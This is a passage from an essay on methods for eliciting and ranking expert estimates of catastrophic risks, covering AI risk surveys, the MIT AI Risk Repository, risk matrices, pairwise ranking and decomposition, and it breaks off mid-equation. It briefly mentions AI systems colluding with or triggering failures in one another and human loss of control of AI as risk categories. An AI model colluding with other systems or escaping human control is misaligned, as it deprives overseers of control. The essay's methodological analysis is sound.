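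If everyone had picked three risks at random, each would have received 12.5%, and even the most popular choice received only about twice that. Three of these five were also in the top five for severity. The largest mismatch Saeri and colleagues mention is overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it, which ranked 8th as a concern but 20th for severity. They suggest that people may notice risks outside their own field for reasons other than severity, or may care about harms the severity scale does not fully capture.

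The second explanation seems likely for overreliance. The organisers defined it to include emotional dependence on AI and weaker social ties, but none of the ten kinds of harm covers loneliness or psychological distress. A participant who was very concerned about people's attachment to chatbots would have had nowhere on the scale to record it. The limit of three choices also matters, because picking one risk left fewer votes for similar ones. Participants could rate both false information and disinformation as highly severe, but voting for both used two of their three choices.

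The two rankings differ in who answered, what they were asked and how they could respond, so the mismatch between them cannot show how much the filter changed the results. The concern question could still help to test the filter, because it includes answers from people who did not claim knowledge of a given risk. Saeri and colleagues have made the study's data public. If the files link each person's claimed knowledge to their three choices, an analyst could compare people who claimed knowledge of a risk with those who did not. For weapons and cyberattacks, the overall 26.8% could reflect the same share in both groups, or 40% among the 84 people who claimed knowledge and 21% among everyone else. A gap like that would show that claiming knowledge goes with concern, but not which came first.

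The data could answer some further questions, again provided that they link individual answers:

- Did people who claimed twenty risks rate a given risk higher than people who claimed three? This would show whether a general readiness to claim knowledge goes with higher estimates.
- How much lower are the medians than the averages?
- Had the 58 people who did not complete all three rounds given lower estimates in the first round? If so, their departure may have made the panel look more worried.

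None of these would reveal what the missing raters would have said, but together they could make a large effect more or less plausible.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They received 170 replies, a response rate of 31%. They asked respondents to rate their own expertise on the survey's questions from 0 to 9, but did not use the ratings to decide who could answer. The average rating was 5.85.

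Respondents were asked to assume that AI able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Its average probability varied widely between the groups:

| Group | Replies | Average probability of an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
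| People at conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 18% |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 6% |

The overall average was 18%, largely because the conference groups supplied two thirds of the replies. Giving each group equal weight would lower the average to 14%.

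The gap between the first and third groups could again reflect either greater knowledge or greater worry to begin with. Müller and Bostrom's design at least lets readers see the gap. Counting only people who claimed to know about the long-term effects of AI might have shown just the higher figures. But the size of the gap is very uncertain, because only 29 of the 100 most cited authors replied and the views of the other 71 are unknown.

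### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in California, reduced this problem by choosing people for their work on AI rather than their interest in its risks. Katja Grace and her colleagues contacted researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. They received 352 replies in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. In each survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

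The organisers also asked how much respondents had already thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. This differs from self-rated expertise, since people can think about a subject for years without learning much, but it is easier to answer honestly. Respondents who had thought very little about it could still give a probability, so an analyst can compare their answers with those of respondents who had thought about it a great deal. The comparison shows whether people who report more thought are also more concerned, which excluding the first group would hide, but not whether the thought or the concern came first.

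The 2023 results, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), also show how much the wording and the averaging method matter. The organisers randomly assigned respondents to different versions of a question about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power:

| Cause named in the question | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 5% | 16.2% |
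| Future advances in AI, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the third answer should not be higher than the first. Yet its median was twice as high. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The MIT study named 24 specific causes, so its figures could be too high for the same reason.

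The averages here were two to three times the medians. The same answers gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%, and a reader who took these for the results of two different surveys might think the experts disagreed. This is another reason to want the medians from the MIT study, which reported averages.

Critics have questioned the AI Impacts surveys because of the organisation's links with effective altruism. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that some people in AI are uncomfortable with a focus on existential risk that they believe takes attention away from other issues. Grace replied that it was hard to prevent criticism of the organisers for being effective altruists, but that she had written about the arguments against worrying about AI.

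The organisers' beliefs could affect the choice and wording of questions, and the difference between the 5% and 10% estimates shows that wording can matter a lot, but those beliefs are not evidence that the answers are wrong. Non-response is easier to measure. Only about 15% of those contacted replied in 2023, and a large sample does not fix this if people worried about AI were more likely to reply. Even so, fewer people had a reason to take part because of the topic than in a survey that recruits specialists in AI risk.

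### Scoring experts on predicting their peers

*Futures with Digital Minds*, a 2025 survey by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, tried a third way to assess experts without waiting for outcomes. Caviola and Saad asked 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters, about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that such systems would exist by 2050. That estimate may never be as easy to check as a forecast about hijacked planes, because people could still disagree in 2050 about whether a particular system has experiences.

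Caviola and Saad also scored participants on how well they predicted the other participants' answers, much as the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did. The score has an advantage over a self-rating because people cannot raise it by claiming to know more. They also do not have to agree with the group to score well. Someone who puts the chance of digital minds by 2050 at 5% but correctly predicts a median of 50% gets full marks.

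As in the tournament, though, a high score may partly reflect how well someone knows the other participants. Weighting answers by these scores could therefore favour well-connected insiders, just as a filter can favour worried specialists. But because everyone answers the main question, an organiser could report the result with and without the weights.

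## Narrowing and ranking a long list of risks

The panel in the MIT study rated 24 risks that came from a list of 1,725. Nobody can judge that many carefully, so organisers usually shorten a list before asking experts to rank it. They can merge similar entries, drop those that fall below a threshold, or have a panel vote in rounds. Each method can remove a risk that deserved a high rank, especially one that few people know about.

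### Merging entries: the AI Risk Repository

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected published lists of AI risks and sorted the entries into common categories. They have updated the collection several times. Their searches found 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these using software that learned which records were relevant, and stopped when it indicated that the rest were unlikely to be relevant. The screening and later recommendations from experts produced 74 documents with 1,725 entries.

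The researchers built the categories by trying to fit the entries into an existing classification and changing it where entries did not fit. The current version has 24 categories. Sorting the entries this way removes repetition and can separate different risks that share a name. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal data from its training or to people's freedom from government surveillance.

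The categories cover 1,506 of the entries, an average of about 63 each. The other 219 were too vague or did not fit the team's definition of a risk. One entry was listed as "Governance - Regulation", with no explanation of how regulation was a risk. Dropping such entries probably loses little useful information.

The rules for choosing documents may leave out more risks. Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications, so they excluded documents about a single type of risk, industry or place, as well as anything not in English. But a new danger may first appear in a specialist paper, and it would then enter the repository only after somebody included it in a broader list.

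A risk can also be missing from a list because it has no category. The MIT AI Risk Repository had 23 categories in December 2024, according to its *Repository Updates* (2024). Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a law firm's summary of a later update, reports a new category for multi-agent risks, such as AI systems colluding or triggering failures in one another. A panel that rated the 2024 list would have had no obvious place to record concern about these risks.

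The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added nine documents and about 200 entries, but the number of categories stayed at 24. This may mean that the list is nearly complete, or that people who already have 24 categories tend to fit new risks into them. Slattery and colleagues did not have two people sort each entry independently, and they have not tested whether outsiders would categorize a new risk the same way they would.

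Merging also hides differences within a category. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, "weapons and cyberattacks" covers both national programmes to build autonomous weapons and individuals who misuse widely available tools. A single rating does not show which of these an expert had in mind.

How organisers divide a list can even change which risk ranks first. Suppose a dam could leak in five ways, each with a 2% chance of destroying it, and an earthquake has a 5% chance of doing so. If organisers list the leaks separately, the earthquake ranks first. If they merge the leaks into "leakage", and the leaks are independent, the combined chance is 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%, so leakage ranks first. Both lists are correct, but the merged one is more useful if a single repair would prevent all five leaks, and the separate one is more useful if each leak needs its own repair.

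### Screening by a threshold

A simple way to shorten a list is to keep only the risks that many documents mention. Requiring a mention in at least 10% of the documents would remove two of the repository's categories, multi-agent risks (7%) and the welfare of AI systems (3%). But the number of mentions measures how much authors write about a risk, which may have little to do with how dangerous it is. The average document covers only 8 of the 24 categories, so many documents will omit even a well-known risk. The repository does not record how likely or severe the risks are.

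Organisers can instead ask experts to score each risk and drop those that score too low. This is fairer to unfamiliar risks if enough people rate them, but an expertise filter may leave very few raters. Suppose a risk's true average among qualified experts is a 12% chance of catastrophe, the threshold is 10%, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, as they did for dangerous capabilities in the MIT study. With 163 raters, the most for any risk in that study, the chance that the measured average falls below the threshold is about 17%. With 34 raters, the fewest, it is 33%, so a less familiar risk is about twice as likely to be dropped as an equally serious familiar one.

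Setting a minimum number of raters would make this worse. If Saeri and colleagues had required 50 raters per risk, they would have dropped environmental harm from the list. The 34 people who rated it put the chance of catastrophe at 12% even with mitigations, as high as for any other risk.

Organisers can check a screening step by having experts review a random sample of the discarded entries. If they recheck 50 of 1,000 and find no mistakes, the share wrongly discarded is probably below 6%, which still allows for up to 60 risks. A small check can therefore reveal a bad screening rule, but it cannot show that no important risks were removed.

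### Voting in rounds: horizon scans

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for emerging issues. William Sutherland, a conservation biologist at Cambridge, has led an annual scan of threats and opportunities for wildlife since 2009. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues explain in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* how 26 participants cut 96 issues to 15.

The group consulted about 700 people, and each participant then proposed two to five issues. The organisers removed six that were outside the scan's scope and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 88. Participants then privately scored every issue from 1 to 1000 for its novelty and its potential impact over the next five to ten years. People get tired and less careful towards the end of a long list, so the organisers prepared three versions of the list in different orders and assigned them at random.

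The organisers turned the scores into ranks and took 35 issues to a workshop. Beforehand, each participant studied four or five issues that somebody else had proposed, so each issue had about three readers. The group discussed the issues one at a time, scoring each again after discussing it. The 15 issues with the best median ranks made the final list.

This procedure treats unfamiliar issues much better than an expertise filter does. Everyone scores every issue, and participants who know nothing about an issue can learn about it before the final vote. The organisers even considered an issue too well known if more than 55% of the participants had heard of it. Participants could argue for keeping such an issue, or one that had ranked too low for the workshop, and they kept one issue this way.

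The scan can still miss a serious risk. Familiar dangers can drop out by design, so the final list is not a ranking of the worst threats to wildlife. The median also gives little influence to a minority. If 12 of the 26 participants ranked an issue first and the other 14 ranked it 60th, its median rank would be 60. Those 12 might be the only participants who understood the issue, and the rescue rule would help only if one of them spoke up.

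The cut-off also depends on practical limits. *A horizon scan of global biological conservation issues for 2024* describes how 31 participants also started with 96 issues, took 37 to a workshop and ended with 15. It is unlikely that exactly 15 issues deserved attention in both years. The 16th may be almost as important as the 15th, so organisers should publish the longer list as well.

It is hard to tell whether the scans pick the right issues. Sutherland and colleagues note that one of their issues for 2016, the rise of artificial superintelligence, has since developed rapidly, but one success among 15 issues a year is weak evidence. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) adds that international agreements partly averted another problem, unregulated fishing in the central Arctic. Such a warning is hard to score, because a problem that was averted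 may still have been a real risk. Mongabay argues that the scans are meant to improve preparedness rather than to be accurate, which is reasonable but makes them difficult to test.

### Rating scales and top choices

Once the list is short enough, the simplest way to rank it is to have experts rate every risk on the same scale. With 24 risks, each expert makes only 24 judgements, and organisers can test consistency by repeating a few items later. The main problem is that people use scales differently. Suppose one person gives issue A a score of 600 and issue B 500, while another gives A 100 and B 900. The averages are 350 and 700, so B scores much higher, although each issue is one person's first choice. Sutherland and colleagues avoid this by converting scores to ranks, but this discards the fact that the second person saw a large difference between the issues and the first saw a small one.

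A risk's mean severity can hide its chance of catastrophe, and adding a second measure does not always help. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a web page with the MIT study's results, plots each risk by its mean severity and its chance of causing at least "substantial" harm. In the page's example, the five levels from negligible to catastrophic have probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, which give a mean severity of 2.55 and a 50% chance of substantial harm or worse. But probabilities of 20%, 30%, 25%, 25% and 0% would put a risk at the same point, with no chance of catastrophe. Both axes are calculated from the same probabilities, so the second adds less information than it appears to.

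Another quick method is to ask experts for their top few risks, as Saeri and colleagues did in the MIT study, where all participants chose up to three main concerns. This method gives almost no information about the order of the risks that few people pick, and the order at the top can be uncertain too. With 272 people, a share of 22% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The five most popular choices were each picked by between 21.6% and 26.8% of participants, so another panel of similar people could easily rank them differently.

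### Comparing risks in pairs

Many people find it easier to say which of two risks is worse than to put a number on either. Pairwise comparison also removes differences in how people use a scale, because someone who would rate everything as severe still has to choose.

Organisers need to narrow a long list of risks before having them compared in pairs, because the number of pairs grows quickly. A list of *n* risks has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 24 risks make 276 comparisons, which would take one person 69 minutes at 15 seconds each. The repository's 1,725 entries make 1,486,950 comparisons, which would take about three years of full-time work at the same pace.

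They can also divide the work. If each of 272 experts judged 20 random pairs of the 24 risks, every pair would get about 20 judgements. Organisers then need a way to turn the results into a single ranking. The usual one is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each risk a strength *s*, and the probability that an expert considers risk *i* worse than risk *j* is

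$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

If three risks have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the first beats the second 4/6 = 67% of the time and the third 4/5 = 80% of the time.

In practice, organisers observe the choices and have to work out the strengths. They look for the strengths that make the observed choices most likely, which are those that satisfy

$$s_i = \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j \ne i} \dfrac{n_{ij}}{s_i+s_j}}$$

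where *W*ᵢ is the number of comparisons that risk *i* won and *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of times experts compared it with risk *j*. Suppose experts compare each pair of the three risks 30 times. The first beats the second 20 times and the third 24 times, and the second beats the third 20 times. The first risk therefore has 44 wins. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the formula gives 44/(30/6 + 30/5) = 4, as it should. The second risk has 30 wins and the third 16, which give 2 and 1. A computer starts with a guess, applies the formula to every risk, and repeats this until the strengths stop changing.

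Only the ratios between the strengths are meaningful, so strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would predict the same choices. The ratios don't show how serious the risks are, and all three could be trivial or all three catastrophic. Organisers who need to know whether a risk is tolerable also need to ask for a probability or an expected loss.

The model also assumes that a single order underlies the answers. Organisers can check this by counting circles, in which an expert says that A is worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. The 24 risks make 2,024 sets of three. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would produce about 506 circles, and the maximum is 572. On a common measure of consistency, an expert who produces 50 circles scores 1 − 50/572 = 0.91, where 1 means no circles. Organisers can use this score to find people who were guessing or had stopped paying attention, though an expert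 can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong.

A panel's majority judgements can form a cycle even when each expert's ranking is consistent. If one expert ranks three risks A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three consider A worse than B, two consider B worse than C, and two consider C worse than A. The model would give all three risks the same strength, which hides the experts' disagreement. Organisers should look at individual rankings before combining them.

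### Best–worst scaling

Best–worst scaling gets more information from each question. Experts see a small set of risks, usually four, and pick the most and the least serious. Jordan Louviere, a marketing researcher, developed the method in the late 1980s. In 1992, he and Adam Finn published an early application that measured public concern about food safety.

An expert who picks the most and least serious risks from a set of four has ranked five of its six pairs, because the most serious risk ranks above the other three and the least serious ranks below the remaining two. With 48 sets, organisers can show each of 24 risks eight times and get 240 pairwise comparisons from 96 choices. The simplest way to score a risk is to subtract the number of times experts picked it as least serious from the number of times they picked it as most serious, then divide by the number of times it appeared. A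 risk that appeared eight times and was picked as most serious five times and least serious once would score (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5.

In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad (2017) compared the two methods by asking people how positive or negative a large number of words and phrases were. With the same total number of judgements, best–worst scaling gave more reproducible results. This supports using it for long lists, but comparing four unfamiliar risks may require reading four detailed descriptions, which takes longer than judging words.

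### Ranking from summary sheets: the Carnegie Mellon method

All the methods so far depend on what experts already know. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (2001), by H. Keith Florig, Granger Morgan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, describes an alternative they developed. Specialists first define the risks and decide which features matter, such as the expected number of deaths, the number a single accident could cause, and how well scientists understand the danger. They then write a summary sheet for each risk, using the same format throughout. Members of the public or officials can do the ranking, because the sheets give them the information they need.

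Participants study the sheets and rank the risks individually. They also say how much each feature matters to them, and the organisers use these answers to calculate a second ranking for each person. If the two rankings differ, the participant may have overlooked something on a sheet or may care about something the features leave out. The group then discusses the risks and agrees on a joint ranking, and individuals can revise their own.

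Kara Morgan and colleagues tested the method in a companion paper with 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks to students at an invented school. Participants' direct rankings were reasonably consistent with the calculated ones, both for individuals and for groups. Different groups also produced similar rankings, and participants were mostly satisfied with the process. Consistency and agreement were lower for a set of risks with especially varied features, so the method may work less well for comparing risks as different as discrimination and the development of biological weapons.

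The method asks a lot of everyone involved. If each sheet were four pages long, 24 risks would mean 96 pages of reading, followed by a long discussion. For comparison, this is what each method would ask of one person:

| Method | Judgements for 24 risks | How to test consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 24 ratings | Repeat some items later |
| Top three | 3 choices | Compare two halves of the panel |
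| All pairs | 276 choices | Count circles |
| Best–worst scaling, 48 sets of four | 96 choices | Compare results from two halves of the sets |
| Carnegie Mellon method | 24 sheets to read, two individual rankings, feature weights and a group ranking | Compare the direct and calculated rankings |

The summary sheets are worth the effort for little-known risks, because they let a whole panel judge a danger that only two or three members have studied. But the sheets give their writers considerable influence. An optimistic estimate on one sheet will affect every participant, and for an unprecedented catastrophe the most important figures may be little better than guesses. Organisers could ask specialists who disagree to write the sheet together and print both estimates.

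### Multiplying scores: Cox's critique of risk matrices

Companies and public agencies often rank risks with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood levels on one axis and severity levels on the other. The cells usually have colours, from green for acceptable risks to red for those that need action. Many users also multiply the two levels to get a score.

Suppose likelihood level 2 means 5% and level 4 means 50%, while severity level 2 means a loss of $1 million and level 4 means $1 billion:

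| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent minor flooding | Level 4 (50%) | Level 2 ($1 million) | 4 × 2 = 8 | $0.5 million |
| Dam failure | Level 2 (5%) | Level 4 ($1 billion) | 2 × 4 = 8 | $50 million |

The scores are equal, but the expected loss from the dam failure is a hundred times as large. If the flooding had a likelihood of 90%, which is level 5, its score would rise to 10 and it would rank above the dam failure, even though its expected loss would be only $0.9 million.

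The multiplication fails because the levels show only an order. Going up two levels multiplies the likelihood by 10 but the severity by 1,000, yet the score counts both increases equally. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 problems with such matrices, including this kind of arithmetic.

One remedy is to use logarithms, because the logarithm of the expected loss is the sum of the logarithms of likelihood and severity. In base 10, the flooding gets −0.3 + 6 = 5.7 and the dam failure gets −1.3 + 9 = 7.7, so the expected loss from the dam failure is 100 times larger. Organisers can therefore add levels instead of multiplying them, as long as each step on both scales multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor.

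Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that the problem goes beyond multiplication. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. They do worst when more frequent harms tend to be milder. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, "high" means above 0.5, and likelihood always equals 0.75 minus severity. A matrix would give the lowest rating to a risk with a severity of 0.4 and a likelihood of 0.35, because both are low, and a medium rating to a risk with a severity of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.15, because its severity is high. Yet the product of severity and likelihood is 0.14 for the first risk and only 0.09 for the second.

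In this example, every risk rated medium is smaller than every risk rated low. Someone who always dealt with the medium risks first would be wrong every time, while someone who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. The pattern is common because people work hardest to prevent the worst accidents, which makes them rarer.

Cox also worked out conditions for a matrix to be at least roughly reliable, which the Eight to Late blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains for project managers. At a minimum, every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. Red and green cells therefore cannot share an edge, because two risks on either side of it could be almost identical.

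Many published matrices break such rules. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a review by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel of 30 papers from the oil and gas industry. Most of the papers coloured the cells inconsistently. Five gave serious risks low scores and the others gave them high scores, a choice that can reverse a ranking. On a scale where 5 is worst, a risk at level 3 for both likelihood and severity scores 9 and outranks one at levels 5 and 1, which scores 5. If the scale is reversed so that 1 is worst, the same risks still score 9 and 5, but the lower score is now the more serious.

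The top category is also a problem because it has no upper limit. In one example from the review, "catastrophic" begins at $20 million, so the matrix puts a $20 million loss in the same category as a $50 billion loss. The MIT study's highest level has the same problem because it covers any financial loss of $100 billion or more.

### The case for matrices

Defenders of matrices mostly accept these faults but argue people should use the tool differently. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, thinks the discussion a matrix provokes is sometimes more useful than the rating. He says a matrix also keeps a workshop on track and draws attention to the largest risks, although it can mislead when its users are inexperienced or have an agenda. *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance from the British Ministry of Defence (MOD), recommends a matrix as a "coarse sift" early in a project, to decide which dangers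 need a fuller analysis.

There is also some evidence that the worst errors are less common than Cox's example suggests. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, built a matrix for 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from blood transfusions. Frequency and severity were negatively correlated (−0.81), so the conditions for Cox's problem were present, yet the matrix put none of the 12 infections in the wrong order. Vatanpour and colleagues found clear errors only when they added four invented infections that followed the same general trend. The matrix rated two of these medium, although their calculated risks, 0.21 and 0.50, were far below that of a common virus it rated low.

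The study is a limited test, because 12 infections fill only a few cells of a matrix and the researchers assigned the severity figures themselves. Risks in the low category also differed by a factor of 1,000, so the matrix was little help in ranking them. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

Their data also show that expected loss is an imperfect way to rank risks. HIV, with a severity of 100,000 and a frequency of one in a million, has the same expected loss (0.1) as hepatitis G, with a severity of 10 and a frequency of one in a hundred, yet many people would give priority to preventing HIV. This does not justify using the multiplied scores, which treat the dam failure and the flooding as equal, because giving extra weight to the worst outcomes would widen the gap between those two risks.

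Experiments on how people read matrices give the defence limited support. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), Holly Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues tested 2,699 people online and found that a matrix was not always better than plain text. Labels that showed the uneven steps between levels helped people understand the matrix. According to a leaflet about the research from the Winton Centre in Cambridge, people using a common type of matrix got only 7 of 18 comparisons right. They also preferred measures that moved a risk into a cell of a different colour, according to the leaflet, and the most numerate people were the most likely to have this preference. Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

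The argument for a coarse sift is the best of these, but a first sift can permanently remove a rare, disastrous risk. Organisers can prevent this by sending every risk at the highest severity level on to the next stage, whatever its likelihood. They should also finalise the list of risks before anyone scores it. A matrix has no rule for how many low risks equal one medium risk, so a department could make a problem look acceptable by splitting it into five smaller ones.

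### When each risk has different raters

An expertise filter creates another difficulty for a ranking, because each risk then has its own group of raters. A risk may rank high because it is serious or because the people who claim to know about it give high figures for everything. Suppose two experts estimate the chance of catastrophe from three risks, each answering only where they claim expertise:

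| | Risk A | Risk B | Risk C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 30% | 25% | – |
| Second expert | – | 5% | 10% |
| Average | 30% | 15% | 10% |

The averages put the risks in the order A, B, C. But each expert rated B 5 points lower than the other risk they assessed. The first expert's answer for B is 20 points higher than the second's. If this difference applied to every risk, the second expert would have given A 10% and the first would have given C 30%. A and C would then tie for first place with an average of 20%, and B would come last with 15%.

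Organisers can make this correction for a whole panel by splitting each rating *y* into parts:

$$y_{ir} = \mu + a_i + b_r + \text{error}$$

Here μ is the overall average, *a*ᵢ is how far expert *i* tends to rate above or below other experts, and *b*ᵣ is how far risk *r* lies above or below other risks. A statistical program estimates all of these together, and the organisers rank the risks by *b*. Log-odds work better for small probabilities, since subtracting 20 points from an estimate of 5% would give a negative probability.

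The correction works only if the groups of experts rating each risk overlap. If the first expert had rated only A and the second only C, nobody could tell whether the difference between their ratings came from the experts or the risks. The MIT participants claimed knowledge of 8.4 risks on average, which probably provides plenty of overlap. Organisers can guarantee overlap by asking everyone to rate the same two or three well-known risks, whatever expertise they claim.

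Pairwise comparisons remove each expert's general tendency to rate risks high or low, but filtering by self-rated expertise leaves few people to compare unfamiliar risks. If 34 of 272 experts claimed to know one risk and 34 claimed to know another, only about four would claim to know both, assuming the claims were unrelated. The Bradley–Terry model can still rank both risks by linking them through others. For instance, if enough people compare each of them with lack of transparency, the model can estimate how the two compare with each other.

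Neither approach removes the effect of a concern that is specific to an expert's own field. An expert who has worked on biological weapons for years, and gives high estimates only for them, will still raise that risk in the ranking. Organisers would again need ratings from people outside the field to see by how much.

When some risks have fewer raters than others, those risks will tend to appear near the top or bottom of the ranking, because the average of a small group is more likely to be extreme by chance. A standard remedy is to move each average towards the overall average, and to move it further when there are fewer raters. Suppose the overall average is 13%, the true averages for different risks have a standard deviation of 4 points, and individual answers about each risk have a standard deviation of 27 points. Organisers should then keep *n*/(*n* + 27²/4²) of a risk's distance from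 the overall average, where *n* is the number of raters. A risk with an average of 20% would move to 18% with 120 raters and to 16% with 34. The adjusted figures are more accurate on the whole, but they make it harder for an unfamiliar risk to reach the top, so organisers should publish the original averages too.

A ranking should also show how uncertain each rank is. In the MIT study, the average estimated chance of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. If we treat the two groups of raters as separate, the confidence intervals imply only about a 55% chance that dangerous capabilities has the higher true average. Many people rated both risks, so comparing each person's two answers would be more precise.

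Self-ratings distort a ranking least when organisers record them without excluding anyone. Organisers can then publish one ranking from the whole panel and another from the people who claim expertise, and discuss the risks whose positions differ. If hardly anyone can judge a risk, it is better to list it separately than to put it at the bottom. Saeri and colleagues did this with the welfare of AI systems, and they warn readers not to take its low ratings as a sign that experts consider it unimportant.

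## Estimating an AI catastrophe from its separate steps

Experts who cannot judge the chance of a whole catastrophe may still know a lot about one part of it. Analysts can therefore split a catastrophe into steps, ask experts how likely each step is, and multiply the probabilities. Safety engineers have long used this approach, called decomposition, in nuclear power and other dangerous industries.

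Suppose a dam fails only if an extreme flood arrives, a spillway gate then jams, and the overflowing water wears the dam away. A hydrologist puts the yearly chance of such a flood at 2%. A mechanical engineer thinks the gate would jam in 10% of such floods, and a geotechnical engineer thinks the dam would then give way 30% of the time. The yearly chance of failure is

$$0.02 \times 0.10 \times 0.30 = 0.0006$$

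or about 3% over fifty years. Each question has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. The gate might jam in only 1% of routine tests but in 10% of floods, because floods carry debris. An analyst who used the 1% figure would underestimate the risk tenfold.

For harms that happen many times a year, such as cyberattacks, analysts usually estimate an expected yearly loss instead:

$$L = N \times A \times P \times D$$

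Here *N* is the number of attackers, *A* is how many attacks each attempts in a year, *P* is the chance that an attack succeeds, and *D* is the damage from a successful one. *P* is often the product of the probabilities of several steps.

Decomposition should make self-ratings more useful, because people judge a specific skill somewhat better than a general ability. The hydrologist can also skip the question about the gate and still answer the others. But an expertise filter can distort the estimate more here than in a single question. In the earlier example of worried and unworried respondents, the filter raised the average by about half. If it did the same to all four factors in the formula, the expected loss would rise about fivefold. The effect may be weaker for narrow questions, since an expert on the number of criminal groups need not be especially worried about AI.

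Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, describe the evidence on whether decomposition improves forecasts as mixed. Decomposition makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but the list of steps may be wrong, and experts may misunderstand which part they are estimating. Rae and Alexander also argue that it is better suited to experts who know particular facts than to experts who understand how the whole system works. The geotechnical engineer might know that the dam could fail without a flood, but a questionnaire with three fixed steps gives her nowhere to record this.

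### How errors multiply

If three factors are each three times too high, their product is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times too high. If instead each factor is equally likely to be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, all three errors are in the same direction only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, two errors cancel and the product is off by a factor of 3. The typical error, measured as a root mean square on a logarithmic scale, is a factor of 6.7.

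For *n* factors with a typical error of 3 each and a correlation of ρ between any two errors, the typical error of the product is

$$3^{\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}}$$

With three steps, this gives a typical error of a factor of 6.7 when ρ is 0, about 15 when it is 0.5, and 27 when it is 1. If experts who estimated the whole risk directly would typically be wrong by a factor of 10, splitting it into these three steps would help only if ρ were below about 0.23. Errors could easily be more correlated than that when the same people answer every question, or when everyone overestimates what AI can do.

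Averaging also overstates the product, even when errors are balanced and independent. The average estimate of each factor is (3 + ⅓)/2 ≈ 1.7 times the truth, so the average product of the three factors is 4.6 times the truth. Estimates that are 27 times too high raise the average much more than estimates that are 27 times too low reduce it. Analysts should therefore report the median as well.

### Biological risk with and without a given AI capability

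A simple way to decompose a risk is to ask how it would change if one particular thing happened first. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Bridget Williams, Luca Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached particular capabilities.

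The experts included faculty at leading molecular biology laboratories, researchers at think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Asked about their own fields, 27 claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 only in biosecurity and 8 only in laboratory biology. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, uses these answers in its summary to describe the panel. The estimates it reports are medians, which give no extra influence to people who claim more expertise:

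| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

Superforecasters gave similar figures for the AI capabilities. The safeguards in the last row are that AI companies keep their models closed and protect them against jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's restrictions), and that governments require sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The median expert thought these safeguards together would remove nearly 90% of the added risk. However, as in the MIT study, rating both situations may have encouraged people to give the second a lower figure.

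The first two rows also imply something about how soon participants expected AI to pass the test. If *c* is the chance that it does so by early 2026, the date in the scenario, and *r* is the risk if it does not, the overall risk is

$$0.3\% = c\,(1.5\%) + (1-c)\,r$$

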